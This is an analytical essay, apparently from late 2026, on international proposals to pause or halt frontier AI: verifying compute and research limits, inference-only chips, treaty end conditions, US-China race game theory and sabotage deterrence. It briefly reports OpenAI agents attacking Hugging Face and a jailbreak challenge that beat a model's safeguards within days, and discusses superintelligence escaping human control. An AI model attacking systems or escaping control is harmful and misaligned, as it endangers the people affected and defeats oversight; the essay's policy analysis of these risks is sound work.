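| Contain existing models | Limit the release of weights | Protect weights from theft | Make models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |

Barnett and colleagues call these ideas "relatively nascent", and some of the grades may be out of date. The grades also measure only technical feasibility, so tracking researchers gets the top mark because governments know how to do it, regardless of what the researchers think of it.

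The measures that are ready now mostly involve people visiting buildings and reading records, while most of those without a prototype would automate control through chips or software. This is why the treaty draft relies so heavily on inspectors. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of work might produce built-in controls that could resist a determined state.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for such technology. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would be a good way to catch a company cheating at its own offices, but much less useful against a secret government project elsewhere.

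### Can anyone verify a limit on research?

Research is harder to inspect than hardware because people can develop ideas without a dedicated facility. But AI researchers usually have to train models to test their ideas, and they increasingly use AI in their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses several checks that take advantage of this.

Inspectors could monitor known chips to make sure nobody uses them for forbidden training, including experiments. They could also use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check all of a model's prompts, tool use, and output for signs that someone was using it for restricted research. Developers could keep logs of their training data for inspectors to review, since better data is one of the main ways to get more capability from the same compute.

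Governments would need classifiers on virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was cheating, because a model can do useful research on relatively few chips. None of these checks would detect researchers who developed a method in one secret data centre and used it for training in another.

Scher and colleagues would also check the results of research. If a developer seeking approval for a medium-sized run wanted to use a method not on the approved list, inspectors would ask where it came from. A developer could evade this check by keeping the method out of declared runs. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach to AI without attracting much attention.

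Verification would therefore work best against the kind of research leading companies do now, with big teams and many experiments, and would be weak against a small group with an original idea. Such a group would still find it hard to build a frontier model if all large clusters were under inspection, unless its idea made large clusters unnecessary.

### The hardwired pause

In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, proposed a different way of controlling training, which they call a "hardwired" pause. As Krueger (2026) describes the plan in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make inference-only chips, which could only run approved models.

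Running a trained model, or inference, reads its weights without changing them, so a chip can leave out operations that training needs and still run the model efficiently. The most extreme design builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by the economist Barry Eichengreen and two of his co-authors on the working paper, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Few customers want a chip that becomes obsolete when the next model comes out, but a pause on new models would make it a better investment.

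As factories produced more of the new chips, owners would phase out the old ones. Researchers could still use some training chips in what Mint calls "scientific preserves", under international control. Holliday suggests in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause could last about ten years. The working paper assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify the other's compliance.

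The main advantage over the MIRI draft is a longer breakout time. Once the old chips were gone, a country that left the agreement would have data centres full of hardware that was practically useless for training. Thieves and smugglers would gain little from the new chips either.

Governments would first have to find the old chips. Krueger says his team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. In Nautilus, the statistician Fithian bases the case on paper trails. AI chips are expensive, so manufacturers and buyers record them, and an American business that bought $10 million worth of computers would report the purchase to claim the tax deduction. This is good evidence that governments could find most chips belonging to taxpaying companies, but weaker evidence that they could find smuggled chips or chips that a state wants to hide. It does not by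 itself establish a figure as precise as 99.9%.

Even if the figure is right, its importance depends on what governments want to prevent. If the world has 20 million AI chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, so 20,000 similar chips would need at least 20 to 30 months for the same job. But 20,000 H100s gathered in one place could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. A search that found 99.9% of chips would therefore be fairly reassuring to someone who wants to hold the frontier where it is, but not to someone who thinks that much smaller runs could become dangerous.

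The plan also needs a way to govern old chips while factories switch over. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development, but he argues that imperfect ones would do for now because a violator would have to tie up 100,000 chips for months while claiming to use them for something else.

Inference-only chips would not make a dangerous model safe. A chip that only runs models could have run the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Safety would depend on which models officials approved. If someone found a serious fault in a model whose weights were built into a chip's circuits, the owner would probably have to replace the chip.

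In *systematically dismantle the ai compute*, on his blog therealartificialintelligence, Krueger suggests the more drastic alternative of getting rid of AI chips and the factories that build them. Nobody would then need to decide which models are safe to run, but people would lose most of the AI services they use now.

### What would a shutdown cost?

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but do not quantify them. They also accept that people would miss out on beneficial AI and that the United States would give up its technological lead. Krueger offers the fairly modest assurance that a hardwired pause need not "tank" the American economy.

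Some of the direct costs are easy to estimate. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so buying a million of them from their owners would cost around $30 billion. The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that this power could be a legal route for gathering chips. But their plan leaves large data centres with their owners, so it would need fewer such payments than a plan that retires the chips.

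The larger cost would probably be the lost value of the models that nobody builds and of the investments companies have made in expectation of them. Nobody can estimate that cost without predicting what those models would do. A hardwired pause would reduce chipmakers' losses, since they could sell replacements, and customers would still benefit from existing AI. Mint warns that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor, and says regulators would have to prevent them from exploiting their position. The MIRI draft would create much the same problem.

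### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

In November 2026, Max Hodak, chief executive of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected that enforcing a halt would require a surveillance state. How much surveillance enforcement would require depends on the plan.

| Measure | Who or what officials would monitor | Effect on an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories, training runs above 10²² FLOP, AI researchers | Little |
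| Whole-Lab Inspection | Staff, messages and work logs at frontier AI companies | None |
| Hardwired pause | Chip factories, and existing chips until owners phase them out | New chips run approved models only |
| Classifiers on all inference | Every prompt and answer | Software reads every conversation with an AI model |

The hardware controls would be far less intrusive than a surveillance state. An H100 is a specialised chip that needs data-centre power and cooling, and monitoring such chips reveals very little about people's private lives. Scher and colleagues point out that two resident inspectors already work at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present.

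Hodak's point is much stronger for AI researchers. Foreign officials could question them about their work, and governments would keep track of their employers. Publishing an improvement to a training method could become a crime. Scher and colleagues cite America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, but they acknowledge that its constitutionality is unsettled. Only a few thousand people might face close scrutiny at first, but the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research, and tens of thousands more people attend the main AI conferences.

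Running classifiers on all inference would affect everyone who uses AI. Many companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but they choose what to look for. Under a halt, an international body could make that choice, and a government might be tempted to add political dissent to the list.

Scher and colleagues reply that continued development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. To prevent abuse of the agreement itself, they propose narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. The comparison is fair if one expects superintelligence soon. It will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because that person would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a danger they consider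 distant or imaginary.

Surveillance might also spread over time, because the technical body would have to lower the 16-chip limit as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to consider home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research partly to avoid this, so the privacy of ordinary computer users would depend on how well governments policed a small number of scientists.

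## How long would a halt have to last, and what could end it?

A six-month government limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would be a pause. MIRI's draft treaty sets the same limit with no end date, which is largely why it counts as a shutdown. The lack of an end date also explains many of the draft's other controls. Nobody could build a secret chip factory in six months, and training methods would probably not improve enough to make the limit ineffective. Both could happen over 20 years, so a long halt needs factory inspectors and research restrictions that a short one could probably do without.

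### Six months, twenty years or never

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted six months to write shared safety protocols. People who want researchers to solve alignment first usually ask for much longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

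Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, would rather slow development than stop it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen suggests taking "maybe a decade or so" over steps that might otherwise take a year. Kokotajlo argues that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. The hardwired pause would also last about ten years.

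*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan is to first build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, then develop a science of measuring intelligence and engineering AI that is safe by design. The institutions presumably come first because the research would be of little use if the halt collapsed before the research was finished.

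In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. He opposes building AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people, because it could replace people and escape their control. Finke cites him as a proponent of never developing certain levels of capability. An agreement based on that view would need no end condition, because it would be intended to be permanent.

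Scher and colleagues at MIRI think a halt might have to last for decades, though they do not name a number of years. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but doubt that it would be enough, because alignment is probably hard and researchers would find it difficult to be confident in any solution. Since experts disagree about how hard alignment is, the group would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it. Even if somebody solved alignment quickly, they add, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

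A shorter halt might be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to gamble on this, because the first AGI systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI systems as alignment researchers has since made automating this research look more promising, though not necessarily for problems that appear only in far more capable systems.

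Suppose governments think the science is equally likely to take less than five years, between five and 20, or longer. A five-year halt would then have a two-in-three chance of ending too early. A 20-year halt would reduce that chance to one in three, but would otherwise last longer than needed. Ending the halt when the science is ready would avoid both errors, provided someone could tell when that was.

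### How earlier treaties end

Researchers have thought much less about ending a halt than about starting one. Finke discusses how a halt could end in a paper he presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He calls anything that loosens an agreement's limits a relaxation condition. A relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good is also a termination condition.

Finke surveyed the main nuclear and biological weapons treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He found that none states criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

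New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired, though nobody had concluded that the weapons were no longer dangerous. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, which had a minimum term of about 14 years and let any of its five members end it for all of them by giving two years' notice.

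Other treaties have no end date but let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

An agreement without an exit clause could still end. Under international law, the members of a treaty can always end it if they all agree, and an unforeseen fundamental change can sometimes justify leaving. Finke gives the plausible example of a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

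These precedents are only a partial guide, because most people who propose a halt want someone to build more advanced AI eventually, whereas nobody signed the Biological Weapons Convention in the hope of developing better biological weapons later.

### Finke's four tests

According to Finke, a good relaxation condition should be accurate, so that members meet it only when the danger has fallen. Accuracy is hard to achieve because companies will try to satisfy the condition whether or not their systems are safe, and other groups may want the limits to stay even if AI becomes safe. The condition should also be verifiable with evidence that every member trusts. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving governments a plausible way out if they change their minds, and it should have a precedent in earlier agreements.

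Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He ranks sovereignty second because a government that felt trapped could break the agreement.

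The table gives his grades.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
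| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to verify, but its end date has no connection with the danger. If the agreement set no condition for ending, members would probably end it only if they all thought the risk had fallen, but they might keep it long after that.

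The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke himself considers such an absence weak evidence, because a good record under strict limits does not show that AI would be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents for 2025, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so members would have to decide how many they could tolerate.

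A single global project would let its members spend more on safety without fear that a competitor would overtake them. However, if the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

Preparedness covers both technical and social progress. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is the hardest to put into words. Members might appoint a council of experts to estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. They would presumably keep the limits for as long as the limits substantially lowered that probability. But some governments might be more cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment, and would not want its estimate to bind them.

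The members could instead require researchers to solve specific technical problems, such as proving that a system meets safety requirements, giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its output, or building a model that resists every attempt to extract harmful answers.

The last of these shows how a condition can seem met when it is not. In a 2025 study that Finke cites, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If passing the first test had been a treaty's condition for raising the limit, governments would have raised it because of a safeguard that failed within a week of public testing.

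Social progress is even harder to assess. Governments could publish plans for dealing with job losses and international tension, and inspectors could easily confirm that they had done so, but it would be much harder to tell whether the plans would work.

### Five years, then new conditions

Finke does not choose among these technical and social conditions. He recommends a five-year agreement whose members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

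Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer but left binding limits to a later agreement, the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI advances too quickly for governments to wait. This order would also let members see how the limits affect safety research before they write the conditions.

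Finke's plan gives negotiators time, but either the United States or China could let the agreement run out without the other's consent if it wanted to resume development. Finke does not explain what would happen if members agreed on neither conditions nor an extension, though the agreement would presumably end. Under the MIRI draft, a review conference would meet every three years, but the agreement would continue unchanged unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to amend it. Either country could therefore stop the other from relaxing it.

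Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Building it would take about four months at the fastest pace so far. If a member gave notice on the day construction began, it would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could start. If it took two months to notice the construction, it would be two months late. With a 12-month notice period, the outsider would have an eight-month head start even if the member gave notice on the first day. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

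Scher and colleagues chose 12 months because they see the departing country as the danger. That country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left, and other countries could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. These conditions would make withdrawal safer for everyone else but do little to protect the departing country's sovereignty. A government that badly wanted to leave might prefer to break the agreement and keep its chips.

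### The Statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

The two conditions in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* differ in how well they meet Finke's tests. "Broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely is a fairly accurate guide to safety because it concerns the danger itself, although scientists can agree and still be wrong. "Strong public buy-in" is a much poorer guide, since an advertising campaign could raise support without making any system safer. It makes more sense as a requirement of democratic consent, or as protection against harms such as unemployment that alignment would not prevent.

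Both conditions are hard to verify. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. That is clearly not a consensus on safety, but the Statement gives no figure for what would count as one. Polls could measure public support, but Finke notes that few countries have good data on attitudes to limiting AI. If every country's public had to agree, any one of them could block an end to the halt, even for countries whose own people were satisfied. Neither condition has much precedent in the treaties Finke surveyed.

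Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause would end once the new department had its staff and rules. Anyone can check whether the department has published rules, but "fully staffed", the wording in The Standard, is less clear. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a strict reading could keep the pause going indefinitely.

The condition is a poor measure of whether AI is safe, because the department could meet it while alignment remained unsolved. This weakness matters less if the rules are good. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Sovereignty is hardly a problem, since Congress can repeal an American law whenever it has the votes.

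Another good precedent is the United States' decision in October 2014 to stop funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, when it had a policy for reviewing such experiments. Evidently, a pause can last three years even if new rules are the only condition for ending it.

### Ending too early and never ending

A pause with a fixed end date can lapse because governments have changed, companies have lobbied against renewal, or one member wants to resume. If Yudkowsky is right that people could not correct a first failure, ending a pause too early would be far worse than waiting a few years too long, which is a good reason to make continuing the default. A hardwired pause would offer some further protection, since a government that changed its mind would need new chips before it could do much training.

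The same safeguards could keep a halt in place after it no longer had a purpose. A country behind in AI might prefer to stop the leading countries from advancing, the companies with approved models would have no new competitors, and the inspectors would have jobs to protect. Scher and colleagues say leaders could shorten the halt if they came to find that acceptable, but under their draft a single member of the Executive Council could block this. If the halt continued, people would go without better medicines or other benefits of AI that developers knew how to build safely.

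A halt can also make its own end condition harder to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions after alignment researchers have built a years-long record of solving problems. If those researchers could study only weak models, they might never build a convincing record, even if their methods would work on stronger ones. The draft allows exceptions for safety testing, and gradually raising the limit would give researchers more capable models to study. But each increase would bring developers closer to the capability level the halt is meant to prevent.

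World leaders might also end a halt because it was failing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A halt could then end before anyone had solved alignment, even if every member still thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

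## Would rival states keep to a halt?

Fear of a rival can also prevent a halt from starting. The most common objection to halting AI development is that if one country stops and another carries on, the first loses its lead and somebody still builds the dangerous system. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes an American version of this objection from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

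A country that stops alone gives up some of its lead, whatever danger it fears. Whether that danger remains depends on what it is. If a superintelligence could escape control and kill everyone, it hardly matters which country built it. But a country that stops to protect its own workers from unemployment might get part of that protection even if no other country stopped.

The objection is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. A halt that included American allies would be more robust, because they control much of the chip supply chain and could withhold its products from anyone who continued training. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A halt by the United States and the EU would therefore cover about 80% of that capacity but leave out China,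 the country most likely to catch up. An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90%.

### How large is the American lead?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares only hacking ability, setting the leading closed models against GLM-5.3, the best model whose weights anyone can download, which was made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

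The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, projects that it could reach nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies are resisting distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one.

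Subtracting the length of a unilateral halt from the American lead gives a rough estimate of the lead that would remain, but it assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they probably would not, because they benefit from following the leaders. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals, which by past experience should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to win back about half of that lead through distillation. They also save money by copying methods that others have already paid to test.

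Suppose the United States halted frontier training for six months while it was seven months ahead of China. Its lead would shrink to one month if Chinese companies kept their pace, or to four months if they worked at half speed without new American models to follow. If the halt lasted two years, China would end up 17 months ahead in the first case and five months ahead in the second. Half speed is only an illustration. Chinese companies would probably move faster than that at first, while they could still learn from existing American models, and then slow down once they had nobody to follow.

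ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. If companies only waited longer to release finished models, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait to distill them. This argument is weaker if distillation is already failing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will fall further behind anyway, but an American slowdown will slow them less.

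Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead, says they can slow down only as much as that lead allows. But nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Some cite Chinese advantages that matter little for frontier models, such as an electricity supply about twice America's, which can't make up for a shortage of chips. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. The worry seems fair, since Sacks's argument applies equally to a lead of six months or 16.

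### When does it pay to race?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to challenge the assumption that a self-interested state always does better by racing. In their model, two states each make one choice. A state that races continues with ordinary precautions, and if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and the risk if it wins is zero. The result depends on four quantities:

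- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose than to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, whichever of them caused the catastrophe.
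- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh capability. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. The table gives a state's average payoff for three values of C, with everything else unchanged.

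| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

For example, when C is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of winning. A win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 on average, and 82% of 0.70 is 0.57.

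When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so both pause. This situation is called Safe Harmony. When C is 5, each state would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. In this situation, called Trust, both want the same outcome, but each has to believe that the other will cooperate. With these settings, Preemption changes to Trust when C reaches about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

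The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2), and C is 2. The leader does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, but the weaker state does better by racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is roughly what American critics of a pause expect China to do. If C were above about 3.6, the weaker state would pause too.

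Both states are more willing to pause if there is less to win. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, two equal states start to prefer a joint pause at C = 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does once C reaches 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because it makes speed worth less.

C depends on how leaders feel about defeat as well as extinction. If W is 1, C = 1 means a catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A leader who thinks extinction is vastly worse than living under a rival's power would choose a C far above 10. A leader who thinks they are about equally bad would choose a C close to zero, and would race even while accepting the 15% risk.

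### How far to trust the model

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the paper's model, each of the two states chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out other countries and domestic politics, and they expect that more competitors would make a joint pause harder.

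They chose 15% based on surveys of AI researchers. They note that typical forecasts of extinction are closer to 5%, and they reach the higher figure by also counting other disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control. With a 5% risk, the two thresholds for equal states would be about 2.9 and 5.2. The second threshold falls because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes a smaller risk also gains less by racing.

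The assumption that pausing is perfectly safe matters more. In the model, a state that pauses can still win by building superintelligence, and it does so without risk. This is closer to a very careful project than to a halt. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption because he thinks careful builders would fail too.

Suppose instead that a state that pauses stops completely and cannot win. If its rival races, the rival wins for certain, and the risk of catastrophe is still 15%. The state that stopped has lost its chance of victory without gaining any safety, so with W = 1 it would have done better to race, however bad a catastrophe would be, and Safe Harmony disappears. A joint halt can still be stable. If both states value the present situation at 0.5, neither gains by breaking the halt once C is above about 2.3. With this change, the model supports the race objection to a unilateral halt but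 not to an agreed one, provided each side can check on the other.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as serious. Their evidence includes the executive order on AI safety that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which somewhat weakens the argument, and most of the other evidence comes from Western countries. Events in 2026 are more persuasive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptional at hacking, alarmed American and Chinese officials that spring, and the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI talks, began to explore them.

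### Did nuclear treaties work?

People on both sides of the debate cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the treaty failed. Five recognised powers had nuclear weapons in 1970, and four more countries have acquired them since. Most American allies did without the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, not because they had signed a treaty. Israel built its arsenal when it was unsure of American support, and most South Koreans now want nuclear weapons because they have similar doubts. On this view, a treaty on AI would fail because Washington has no comparable protection to offer countries that give up advanced AI.

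The opposite case is that fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people expected before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, though many more could have built them. Israel probably had its first weapons before the NPT existed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and later built them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

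The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American power. When South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States pressed it to stop and to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. The treaty gave Washington a standard to enforce and inspectors to help, but it would probably have achieved much less without a powerful country behind it. The Free Beacon is right that the NPT did not work by itself, but the treaty's record is weak evidence that such treaties are useless. Supporters of a shutdown, however, need a perfect record, and the NPT's falls short of that.

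The NPT is also an awkward comparison because it let the strongest countries keep their weapons. A US-China halt would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted 30 years. The Soviet Union broke that treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, which American satellites spotted. The two countries also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades afterwards.

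A large data centre is more like the radar, and research on better training methods is more like the biological laboratories. If the comparison holds, rival states would be much more likely to keep to a limit on large training runs than to a ban on research.

The ozone treaties, on which Finke models his proposal, offer a more hopeful example. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, points out in the Korea Times article that scientists announced the ozone hole less than two months after the first treaty, and that binding limits followed in 1987. But industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals at a tolerable cost, and no country hoped to dominate the world by producing more of them.

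### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, suggested an alternative to a treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from dominating the world with superintelligence or losing control of it. If each state expected this, none would attempt such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

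A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, hack the data centre's power or cooling systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage could deter a rival from racing without succeeding every time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races against a pausing rival gets 0.57 when C is 1. If sabotage cancelled its gain in speed, the racing state would win only half the time and get 0.35, which is less than the 0.50 it would get by pausing. Deterrence also requires no signed agreement and little trust, which makes it attractive when a treaty seems out of reach.

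But each state would have to notice a dangerous project in time and judge correctly when it had gone too far. AI companies improve their models gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to strike, and a rival that discovered a much better training method might not need a conspicuous new data centre. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide its projects. An attack could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat would also do little to stop two states from advancing towards superintelligence side by side if each decided that the other's progress did not yet justify the risk of war.

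Deterrence and a treaty overlap, because MIRI's draft treaty would also allow members to disrupt a forbidden project. The treaty would add agreed limits and inspections, so a state would be less likely to attack because of a mistake.

### Where US-China talks stand

The Los Angeles Times reports in its May article that when American and Chinese officials began talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

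At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the first round was due in November, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it might cover AI agents that nobody can control.

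Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

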